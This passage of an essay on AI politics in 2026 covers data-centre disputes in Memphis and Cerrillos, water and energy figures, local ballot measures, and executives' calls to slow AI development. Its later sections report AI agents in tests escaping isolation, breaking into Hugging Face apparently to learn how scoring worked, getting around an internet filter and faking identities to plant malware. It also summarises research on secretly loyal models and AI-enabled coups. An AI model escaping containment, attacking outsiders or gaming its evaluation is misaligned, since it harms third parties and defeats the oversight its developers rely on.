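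The NAACP sued on 14 April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, asking Judge Debra Brown to stop xAI from running the turbines without permits. In June, the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side and called the data centre "a matter of paramount national security". According to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*, a Pentagon official said the military uses a version of Grok for targeting within Maven, the system that staff used to prepare target lists in Iran. On 19 October, Brown let the department join the case but ruled that it couldn't end a private suit. On 30 October, she refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case and held that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules.

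The judge had not ruled on the NAACP's request for an injunction by then. xAI said in August that it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted power plant, which could take at least a year. Even if xAI loses, it may therefore have used most of the turbines for as long as it needed them. The liability claim only partly fits the case. The federal government did try to shield an AI company from a suit over a present harm, but its argument was about war and energy, not extinction.

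### Google's wells in Cerrillos

Google's Chilean subsidiary, Dataluna, applied in 2019 to build a $200 million data centre in Cerrillos. Tania Rodríguez León of Mosacat, a local water group, told Napoli Monitor in *Santiago del Cile, una comunità in lotta contro il datacenter di Google* that the project seemed like a good thing at first. Then residents, who depend on groundwater, learned that the company had bought rights to extract 228 litres a second and planned to use 169 of them for cooling.

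On 19 August 2019, a month after accepting the application for review, officials received a request for a public consultation and rejected it as late. That December, residents voted against the project in an informal local referendum.

The ruling of the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), the environmental court in Santiago, describes how Chile's water authority changed its assessment of the project. On 31 January 2020, the authority wrote that it couldn't rule out that a 60-centimetre fall in well levels would be a significant harm. The environmental assessment service asked it to clarify, and a week later the authority concluded that there would apparently be no effect. It reasoned that the previous owners of the water rights had never paid the fee for leaving them unused, so they had presumably already been pumping the water. It admitted that it had no field measurements to confirm this.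 Officials approved the project on 24 February.

The municipality and 14 residents went to court. In 2022, Google proposed to cool the servers with air, and the municipality and 13 of the residents withdrew, according to Climate Case Chart. The remaining resident, Claudia Fuentes Lizama, continued alone and largely won. The court found that the aquifer was highly vulnerable, since Chile had already closed it to new water rights and the country had been short of water for more than a decade. On 26 February 2024, the court annulled part of the permit and barred construction until officials had reassessed the effect on the aquifer, taking climate change into account. The judges found that nobody had adequately ruled out serious damage, as Chilean law required the company to do, but they did not find that the data centre would drain the aquifer.

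That September, Google said it would rework its plans from scratch, as Reuters' *Google takes Chile data center plans back to square one* (2024) reported. In June 2026, it proposed a new design for the same site, with 63 air-cooling units and no water for cooling. The design also includes 44 backup generators and would store 695.9 tonnes of diesel. Until January 2026, storing more than 80 tonnes of flammable material required an environmental assessment, but the limit is now 1,000 tonnes. On 16 October, the assessment service decided that the project didn't need an assessment, according to OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026).

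Mosacat and an allied group object that the project isn't new, because its owner, site and budget are the same. They now worry about noise, heat and the risk of diesel leaking into the aquifer, according to El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026). Google says it hasn't decided whether to build. The residents have won the dispute over water, but they still haven't had the official consultation they asked for seven years ago.

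### "Empire of AI" and a factor of a thousand

The journalist Karen Hao made Cerrillos famous in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI that also describes the people and places the industry draws on. She compares AI companies to colonial empires, which took land, labour and resources and justified this with a civilising mission. For AI companies, that mission is building AGI. In Hao's account, those who expect AGI to save humanity and those who expect it to destroy humanity both conclude that the right people must build it first. OpenAI decided to do this by using more and more compute, and its rivals followed, so the industry needs ever more land, electricity and water.

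Memphis fits this account better than Cerrillos does. Musk had warned about extinction for years and signed the pause letter before he rushed to build Colossus to catch up with OpenAI. But a company that wanted only customers might have built just as quickly. Google planned the Cerrillos site in 2019 for data storage, and had run another data centre in Quilicura, also in Santiago, since 2015. Demand for search, email and video is enough to explain both Google sites.

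Hao also wrote that the Cerrillos data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's roughly 88,000 residents. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, showed that this couldn't be right, because it implied that each resident used about 0.2 litres a day, less than a person needs to drink to stay alive. Hao (2025) then confirmed that a Chilean government document had labelled cubic metres as litres, which made the residents' water use appear 1,000 times smaller than it was.

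Google's maximum was 169 litres a second, or 5,329,584,000 litres over a 365-day year. The comparison is the ratio of this total to the water residents used in 2019.

| | With the document's wrong unit | With the right unit |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' use in 2019 | 5,097,946 litres | 5,097,946,720 litres |
| Use per resident per day | 0.16 litres | 159 litres |
| Google's maximum for a year | 5,329,584,000 litres | 5,329,584,000 litres |
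| Google's maximum divided by residents' use | 1,045 | 1.045 |

According to the corrected sentence, the data centre could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos. That is still a lot for one company to take from a depleted aquifer, but it is a thousandth of the amount given in the first edition.

Masley thinks even this is misleading, because 169 litres a second was a ceiling, and Google's data centre in The Dalles, Oregon, used about a fifth of a similar allowance. Hao replies that there is no agreed discount for a data centre that hasn't been built, and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain when it sought 48% more. Rest of World's *US Tech Giants Building Dozens of Data Centers In Chile* (2024) found that Google could take 50 litres a second at Quilicura, also in Chile, or about 1.58 billion litres a year. Radio Polar's *EL AGUA QUE USA LA INTELIGENCIA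 ARTIFICIAL TAMBIÉN PROVIENE DE CHILE* (2026) gives Google's own figure for its use there in 2024 as about 458 million litres, which is 29% of the allowance. The same proportion in Cerrillos would be about 1.5 billion litres a year, or as much as 27,000 residents use. This is only a rough guide, because the two data centres may differ, but Hao's "could use" needs a note that the figure is a ceiling.

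Masley runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, according to WIRED (2025), so he belongs to one of the movements that Gebru and Torres criticise. But his correction was right, and Hao thanked him for it.

### Local effects and world totals

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of global electricity use, and 485 TWh in 2025. It projects about 950 TWh for 2030. If Colossus 2 ran at 946 MW all year, it would use 8.3 TWh, or 1.7% of the data-centre total for 2025.

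Most of that electricity has gone to uses other than AI, such as banking and video streaming. A report prepared for an IEA programme put AI's share at 5% to 15% in recent years and projected 35% to 50% by 2030. On those figures, AI used between 21 and 62 TWh in 2024 and would use between about 330 and 475 TWh in 2030, accounting for at least half of the growth in data centres' electricity use.

Hao's second correction was about global water use. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year by 2027. In the study she cited, that figure was the amount that data centres and the power stations supplying them would withdraw, most of which returns to its source. Consumption, meaning water that evaporates, was projected to be about a tenth as much. In *The AI water issue is fake*, Willison quotes Masley's estimate that US data centres used about 0.2% of the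 fresh water the country consumed in 2023.

These totals are good evidence against the claim that chatbots are draining the world's rivers. But they don't measure the effects on people in Cerrillos, who drink from one aquifer, or on people in Southaven, who live near 69 turbines. One neighbourhood can bear much of the burden even when the national average is tiny. Equally, a badly chosen site in Chile doesn't show that AI as a whole uses too much water.

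### Permits as leverage

AI Now has urged states and towns to use their powers over data centres, partly because it expects little from the federal government. An AI company can hire lobbyists and write its own safety plan, but it needs land, a grid connection and often water to train a large model. Town councils, state regulators and utility commissions control these, and they can refuse or set conditions before the company has spent most of its money. Many of these officials are elected in places where a few hundred votes can affect the result.

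Voters in Georgia used this leverage in November 2025, when they elected two Democrats to the commission that regulates the state's electric utility. One of them, Peter Hubbard, said data centres were voters' second-biggest worry, after the cost of living, according to WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). The tracking project Data Center Watch counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between March and June that year, though most of a delayed project may still get built.

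Companies can also move operations to another jurisdiction. xAI has a data centre in Tennessee but put the turbines that power it in Mississippi, where the regulator did not require a permit. Communities therefore have the least leverage where neighbouring governments compete for the same investment, unless a state or federal rule covers them all.

Electricity rates offer more leverage than water because nearly everyone pays them. The independent monitor of PJM, the grid that covers Ohio and all or parts of a dozen other states, estimated that data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for 2025–26. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024 prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more, because the grid's fixed costs were spread over more sales. Whether a new data centre raises its neighbours'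 bills depends on how much spare capacity there is and on who pays for new lines and power stations, which a utility commission can decide.

### Jobs and taxes

Supporters of data centres say they bring jobs and tax revenue without adding many children to schools or cars to roads. The best evidence comes from Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. The legislature's audit commission reported in 2024 that the industry supported 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion of economic output a year in the state. In the five places where the industry was most established, it supplied 1% to 31% of local revenue. The commission also found that most data centres used no more water than a large office building.

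However, most of the jobs were in construction. A typical large data centre needed about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction but only about 50 once it opened, far fewer than the thousands of permanent jobs a town might expect. The state also gave up $928 million of sales tax in 2023 through an exemption for data centres. The commission concluded that the exemption was moderately good for the economy, so Virginia may well have gained overall.

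In a smaller example, Applied Digital is building a $3 billion, 280 MW data centre in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people. The mayor expects it to bring in $1.65 million in taxes by 2028, or about $1,750 per resident, according to Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026). But North Dakota exempts the servers and cooling equipment from its 5% sales tax, which saves the company $50 million on every $1 billion of equipment.

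### The votes of November 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 candidates for Congress and for governor were promising national or statewide moratoriums. Local proposals varied more. Some towns in Ohio proposed a complete ban, and others proposed a cap of 25 MW, about a fortieth of Colossus 2. Towns in Maine considered 180-day pauses. One measure in Kansas imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

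On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, where 325 of 430 voters turned down a proposal to require independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. Others count up to 47 measures but agree that nearly all passed. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters rejected data-centre development.

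These towns weren't a random sample, because residents had often organised to get a measure on the ballot. But in an August survey by Heatmap, 75% of respondents also opposed a data centre in their own community, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

Jamil Davis, who canvassed for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Capital B that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time. In Sunbury, Ohio, 78% voted for a 25 MW cap that blocks a planned $2 billion Amazon site. The organiser Trey Dockendorf said it "gives us more of a say", according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. Others mentioned noise, farmland and tax breaks. Extinction wasn't among the reasons given in these reports, which fits the message tests in which it came last. The voters still put binding limits on some of the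 industry's growth, which the Future of Life Institute had failed to do with its pause letter.

Candidates who backed moratoriums also did well. Amy Acton, who supported a statewide moratorium, was elected governor of Ohio. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won after promising to halt new approvals immediately, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*. They write for More Perfect Union, which campaigns on the issue. Voters also had many other reasons for choosing these governors.

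A moratorium on new data centres could strengthen Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the cloud providers that AI Now most wants to weaken. These companies own a large share of existing data centres. The National Law Review's lawyers tell clients that existing sites will face less new competition under a moratorium and may be able to charge higher rents. Rules about who pays for the grid or which turbines need a permit avoid this problem if they apply to existing sites as well as new ones.

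## The 2026 call by AI executives to slow down and the critics' answer

Two months before American towns voted to limit data centres, several of the best-known AI executives said their industry should slow down. Critics who had argued for three years that such warnings served the companies now had to respond to executives proposing limits on their own work.

### From Hugging Face to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

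In July 2026, OpenAI tested two of its models on hard cybersecurity problems, running them as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to PBS, OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards against hacking for the test and had tried to keep the agents off the internet. They got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for a solution to the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Singal adds in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it.

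In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Geoffrey Hinton then told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% risk within a decade was "not unreasonable", Ball recounts.

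On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). Second, he thought a swarm like the one in July, but more capable, could be catastrophic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

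He made three proposals. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether it kept its safety promises and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal.

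Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting". He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying the 2023 models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thought an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI as well. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Savage Minds' *AI as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also joined the call. The executives drew suspicion from outside the left too. Vice President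 JD Vance called the warnings a "Trojan horse", according to the same piece.

### Who pays the evaluators?

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, replied five days later in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, and he agrees with him that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but he objects to letting the industry shape its own rules. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and Amodei would revise them if they got in the company's way.

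Karpf's best argument is that pay would compromise the evaluators' independence. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who were paid that much by Anthropic would depend on the company they were checking, while those who earned a fifth as much, $80,000, would eventually apply for jobs there. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires those supervisors to be there. He thinks the evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

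The Enron comparison shows that legally requiring an audit isn't enough. Enron was a listed company and had to have an auditor, but it chose and paid Andersen itself. American bank regulators avoid this problem by charging banks fees and hiring the examiners themselves. An AI regulator could do the same, and could perhaps charge enough to pay examiners salaries that compete with Anthropic's.

Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei asked governments to require other companies to admit evaluators, and Karpf himself acknowledges that Amodei wants the government to mandate testing and audits. The more serious charge is that Amodei favours rules that Anthropic already follows and that would cost its competitors more.

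Some of Amodei's other conditions support this charge. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to restrict exports of advanced chips to China and to stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Both measures may be good for national security, but they would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors.

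Whether a speed limit would benefit Anthropic depends on how the limit is designed. Suppose officials could measure capability on a single scale, and Anthropic scored 100 and a rival 90. If each company were allowed to improve by 5% a year, they could reach 105 and 94.5 after one year, and Anthropic would keep its lead. If no company were allowed to go above 105, the rival could catch up. Legislators who want to slow AI without protecting the leader should therefore prefer a common ceiling.

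They should also be wary of letting companies set the limit themselves. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, which is presumably one reason Amodei says some coordination would be "legally challenging". An agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on how fast to improve their models might make everyone safer, but it would also give three companies joint control over their industry's most important decision, which the same limit set by a legislature would not.

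In November, Amodei moved closer to this solution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he reported that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic and proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. This goes much further than the 2023 extinction statement because it would bind every company, which is what a frightened executive should want. However, he still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and offers only an early outline, so a bill with an actual limit would be a much better test of how far he is prepared to go.

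### What AI Now wanted to discuss

AI Now's staff gave several answers, which don't all depend on the same view of the danger. Heidy Khlaaf called the extinction claims unsubstantiated and again pointed to established risk-assessment methods.

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz shares her doubts about the forecasts. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), she calls them guesses and argues that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless". In 2023, nine forecasters put the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. Another study, which involved 89 people with good forecasting records as well as other experts, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. The figures cover different periods and outcomes, but those differences are unlikely to explain an 80-fold gap.

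Véliz is right that nobody should treat such numbers as measurements. But not knowing the risk doesn't make it small, and even the lower figure, 0.38%, would be alarming if it were right, since it amounts to about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Her better point, about responsibility, is that the people who bear most of the risk aren't the ones making the decisions. She compares those at risk to the public before the 2008 financial crisis, when bankers gambled with other people's money.

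According to AI Now's *Press* page, its researcher Boyan Milanov told the *New York Times* that companies are responsible for failing to follow standard cybersecurity protocols. This argument applies whether or not extinction is possible, because companies should secure their tests regardless. In another *Times* article the same day, Kate Brennan tried to move a discussion of AI rules from abstract risk to the harm done by companies "willing to gamble with our lives and our economy". Coxon had used almost the same words about the same companies, but he was thinking of superintelligence rather than the present harms Brennan had in mind.

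The People's AI Assembly in New York on 19 October gave these arguments a larger audience. The speakers included Zohran Mamdani, Lina Khan and the writers Arundhati Roy, Naomi Klein and Karen Hao. Mamdani backed a major expansion of New York's data-centre moratorium and said that AI's rapid spread was not inevitable. Roy later called AI "capitalism's final destination". The assembly took place two weeks after the City Council's hearing, where former laboratory employees had drawn most of the attention. Brian Merchant, AI Now's journalist in residence, titled his account of the assembly "The big tech defectors you're not hearing about".

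Ball reports that Emily Bender also complained that journalists believed people in the industry too readily, while ignoring critics or putting them in a "sceptics box". Her complaint about whom journalists treat as experts fits the authority claim. Coxon is an odd example of that claim, though, because he was a junior researcher who had just left, and he used the authority the companies had given him to attack them.

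### The dispute over "rogue" AI

Headlines after the July attack said OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue". In a broadcast interview that the AI Now Institute summarises, Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called this the wrong story and said basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". In her view, attributing autonomy or intent to models helps OpenAI escape responsibility and makes its products look extremely powerful.

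Gary Marcus agreed about the engineering, telling PBS that it was "amateur hour" and that OpenAI had not spent enough time talking to cybersecurity companies. Higgins (2026) goes further in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, arguing that AI can't take independent actions and that people use "rogue" for behaviour that companies didn't expect but hadn't restricted.

Higgins was writing about agents that had accessed Australian and American government databases. He relied partly on a post in which Sam Altman mentioned a review of the agents' internet use, which is weak evidence that no restriction existed. The known incidents also differ. The details below come from PBS, Higgins, Anadolu Agency and two articles in Common Dreams.

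| What the agents broke into or accessed | Internet access | First public account |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, a software service (before July) | Limited, but the agents got through | Press |
| Hugging Face (July) | None intended, but the agents got through | Hugging Face |
| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | Faulty test set-up | Anthropic |
| Another company (Meta's model) | Open because of a contractor's mistake | Meta |
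| Government databases (OpenAI's agents) | Unclear | OpenAI |

Higgins's description, "unexpected but not restricted", fits some of the incidents fairly well, including Meta's, where a contractor had given the model access to the open internet. It doesn't fit the most serious one, the Hugging Face incident, because the agents there got past a barrier.

On the other side, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner (2026) calls the July attack the first that AI "conceived, designed, and executed". She writes that AI developers had long expected something like it and that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent it.

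Khlaaf and Toner seem to contradict each other about prevention, probably because they are talking about different things. Khlaaf is right that no agent could have reached Hugging Face if OpenAI had run the test on machines with no physical connection to the outside world. But customers want agents that can use the internet, so a company can't keep its products on disconnected machines. It has to rely on the agent not attacking anyone, which nobody can yet guarantee.

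Toner's account also doesn't excuse OpenAI. A company that expected its agents to attempt a break-in had more reason to contain them, and it shouldn't have lowered its safeguards without strengthening the barrier. The attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October took roughly this view when they cited the danger of rogue agents against the company. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) likewise argue that companies should be liable for such incidents and that preventing them is still an unsolved problem.

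"Rogue" is useful if it means only that nobody ordered the behaviour, but misleading if it suggests that nobody is to blame. Even someone who doesn't believe the agents had desires can find it worrying that hundreds of them attacked a company their users had never mentioned.

Khlaaf's other complaint, that the story advertises OpenAI's models, has some support. Komaitis (2026), in *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agent Isn't Alignment*, quotes Emma Toth of The Verge, who found that OpenAI's account "oddly reads like an advertisement" for its technology. Common Dreams' *An AI Smarter Than the Humans Running Things Now?* goes further, observing that such disclosures came "conveniently" as the companies courted investors. But Hugging Face made the attack public before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI evidently hadn't planned the story, though it may have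 used it to its advantage.

### What the companies kept and what they gave up

The best evidence that the warnings are self-serving is that the companies have kept raising money and building. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft documents for a stock-market listing, and that Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion. Karpf writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Juliette Kayyem, a homeland-security expert at Harvard, said she would believe he was serious if the IPO were cancelled.

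Cancelling the listing would show that Amodei was willing to give something up, but it wouldn't necessarily slow Anthropic, because a company can raise large sums privately, as xAI did with its $20 billion. Going ahead with the listing might make it harder to slow down later, because new shareholders would have bought in expecting growth. Altman had said the day before Amodei's essay that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. That partly meets Kayyem's test, although Altman could have had ordinary financial reasons.

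According to Mint's *AI race*, Anthropic also warned investors about "existential" dangers in its prospectus. The warning is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, because companies that sell shares must disclose serious risks or investors can sue them. A cautious lawyer would have included it whatever Amodei believed.

Development has also continued. Big Technology notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to build AI that can improve itself, which is the first danger Amodei named. In his November essay, he admitted that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but argued that Anthropic can raise the industry's standards more effectively if it leads. This may be true, but it is also convenient, because it gives Anthropic a safety reason to do what its investors would want anyway.

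Other facts fit the critique less well. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September, after an agent got around an internet filter, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training and testing its most capable models with tools. Days later, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. Anthropic also stopped some cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier training for several weeks.

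Withholding a finished product is an expensive way to advertise it. However, OpenAI made these decisions while investigators were looking into its failures, and a company that feared lawsuits would also have been careful. The pauses show that the companies will sometimes accept costs for safety, but not that fear of extinction was the reason.

The resignations are better evidence of sincerity. Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested, according to NDTV. Big Technology points out that whistleblowers can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but given investors' valuation of the company, he probably gave up more than a book would earn him. His sincerity doesn't prove that Amodei is sincere, let alone that either is right about the danger.

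Evidence about the incidents no longer comes only from the companies. In *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, Constantin (2026) reports that Britain's government safety institute disclosed a test in which an agent faked identities to plant malicious software. The institute had no product to sell or shares to list. Its disclosure also makes it harder to blame the incidents on one careless company, although the institute may have been careless too.

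METR's independence is more doubtful. Karpf cites a critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR nevertheless published findings about the July attack that embarrassed OpenAI. An evaluator without legal powers can therefore be useful, at least when the company has already suffered a public scandal and has good reason to cooperate.

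### A divided left

Politicians on the left mostly thought the executives had asked for too little. Representative Ro Khanna, who compared the executives to priests speaking Latin, wanted to ban AI that improves itself. Senator Bernie Sanders said people racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. He wanted a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

Sanders treats extinction and corporate power as compatible subjects. In mid-September, he spoke at the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The New Republic reports that he attacked the "handful of the richest people in the world" who make nearly all decisions about AI. He also promoted a data-centre moratorium and a bill to distribute AI companies' wealth and give the public a role in managing them. At the same event, Representative Greg Casar previewed legislation to ban the development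 of superintelligence, which he and Sanders planned to release the following week.

Like the bright-line rules that AI Now and its allies proposed in 2023, such a ban applies to every company and gives none of them a licence to sell what others can't. But officials can tell whether a company is selling emotion recognition, because it already exists. To enforce a ban on superintelligence, which doesn't exist, they would have to predict which training runs might produce it. They would probably need advice from people who have trained large models, and most of those people work for the companies.

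The coalition behind a ban is also fragile. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, spoke at the same assembly and said that Americans wouldn't be "supplicants to the oligarchs". But Sanders wanted Trump to make a deal with China to slow AI down, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from the technology.

Others on the left distrust the whole subject. The Common Dreams writer who called the incidents convenient praises Sanders for naming AI's documented harms but questions why he ranks superintelligence above them. In this view, the ruthless, domineering machine that people fear is modeled on those who already run companies and empires. That may explain why films portray superintelligence as they do, but it doesn't show how an actual system would behave, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without needing a capitalist personality.

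In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Émile Torres (2026) attacks both the companies and the technology, accusing the companies of deploying "extremely dangerous technologies" without the people's consent. The danger strengthens the charge of tyranny, because building something harmless without public consent would hardly be tyrannical. The journalist Chris Hedges expresses a similar view in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*. He takes the July attack seriously but thinks the greatest risk comes from owners such as Altman and Musk.

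The disagreement reached the Democratic Socialists of America, whose New York members had written the guide for people testifying at the Council hearing. Capelouto (2026), in *How AI divided New York's democratic socialists*, wrote that members agreed the industry was bad but disagreed about why. The reason matters for policy because someone who objects mainly to the owners could accept very powerful AI under public ownership, while someone who fears losing control of it would want to stop a public laboratory too.

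The warnings continued that autumn when Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause and a ban. Like Sanders and Khanna, she saw the warning as a reason to take decisions away from executives.

### Safety researchers who fear the owners

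Some researchers who study catastrophic risk consider concentrated power one such risk. A permanent dictatorship would drastically limit humanity's future even if nobody died, so it counts as an existential risk under the usual definition.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most detailed case in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in 2025. They start from the fact that seizing a country has required many people's help. Soldiers have to obey, and officials have to keep the state running. The chance that some will refuse has been an important protection against tyranny. If AI could do their work, a small group might no longer need them.

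Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve him, even when governments later used it. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. They recommend training models to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems.

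Their argument is speculative because it depends on abilities that AI may not acquire for years, if ever, whereas AI Now's market evidence concerns chips, contracts and cloud computing that already exist. But both arguments assume that a few executives and officials shouldn't have unchecked control of the most capable AI. People who work on extreme risk have therefore given another reason to support AI Now's cause, and they aren't doing so to protect the companies.

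They also give critics a better objection to parts of the slowdown. Musk suggested that research would continue while companies withheld new capabilities from the public. That might prevent criminals from misusing a model, but it would also widen the gap between what a company can do and what everyone else can do. Davidson and his co-authors worry about this kind of exclusive access. Shelving a public release has the same disadvantage if the company keeps using the model internally. A slowdown would reduce this danger only if it also limited what companies build and use themselves and let outsiders see what they were doing.

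This overlap makes it hard to argue that existential-risk framing itself strengthens the companies. Amodei uses the framing to argue for evaluators and coordination, Sanders to argue for a ban, and Davidson and his co-authors to argue for checks on the people in charge. The critique is much stronger against particular remedies, especially those that let the companies choose their own inspectors or set their own pace.

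The overlap also exposes a problem for AI Now. Amodei, Karpf and the writer in Savage Minds all blame competition for the risks companies take. If they are right, breaking up the largest companies could make the race worse by adding competitors. AI Now could answer that public rules should limit every company. But then it would need to say how fast AI should advance, and a critic who considers the danger unproven has little basis for choosing a speed.
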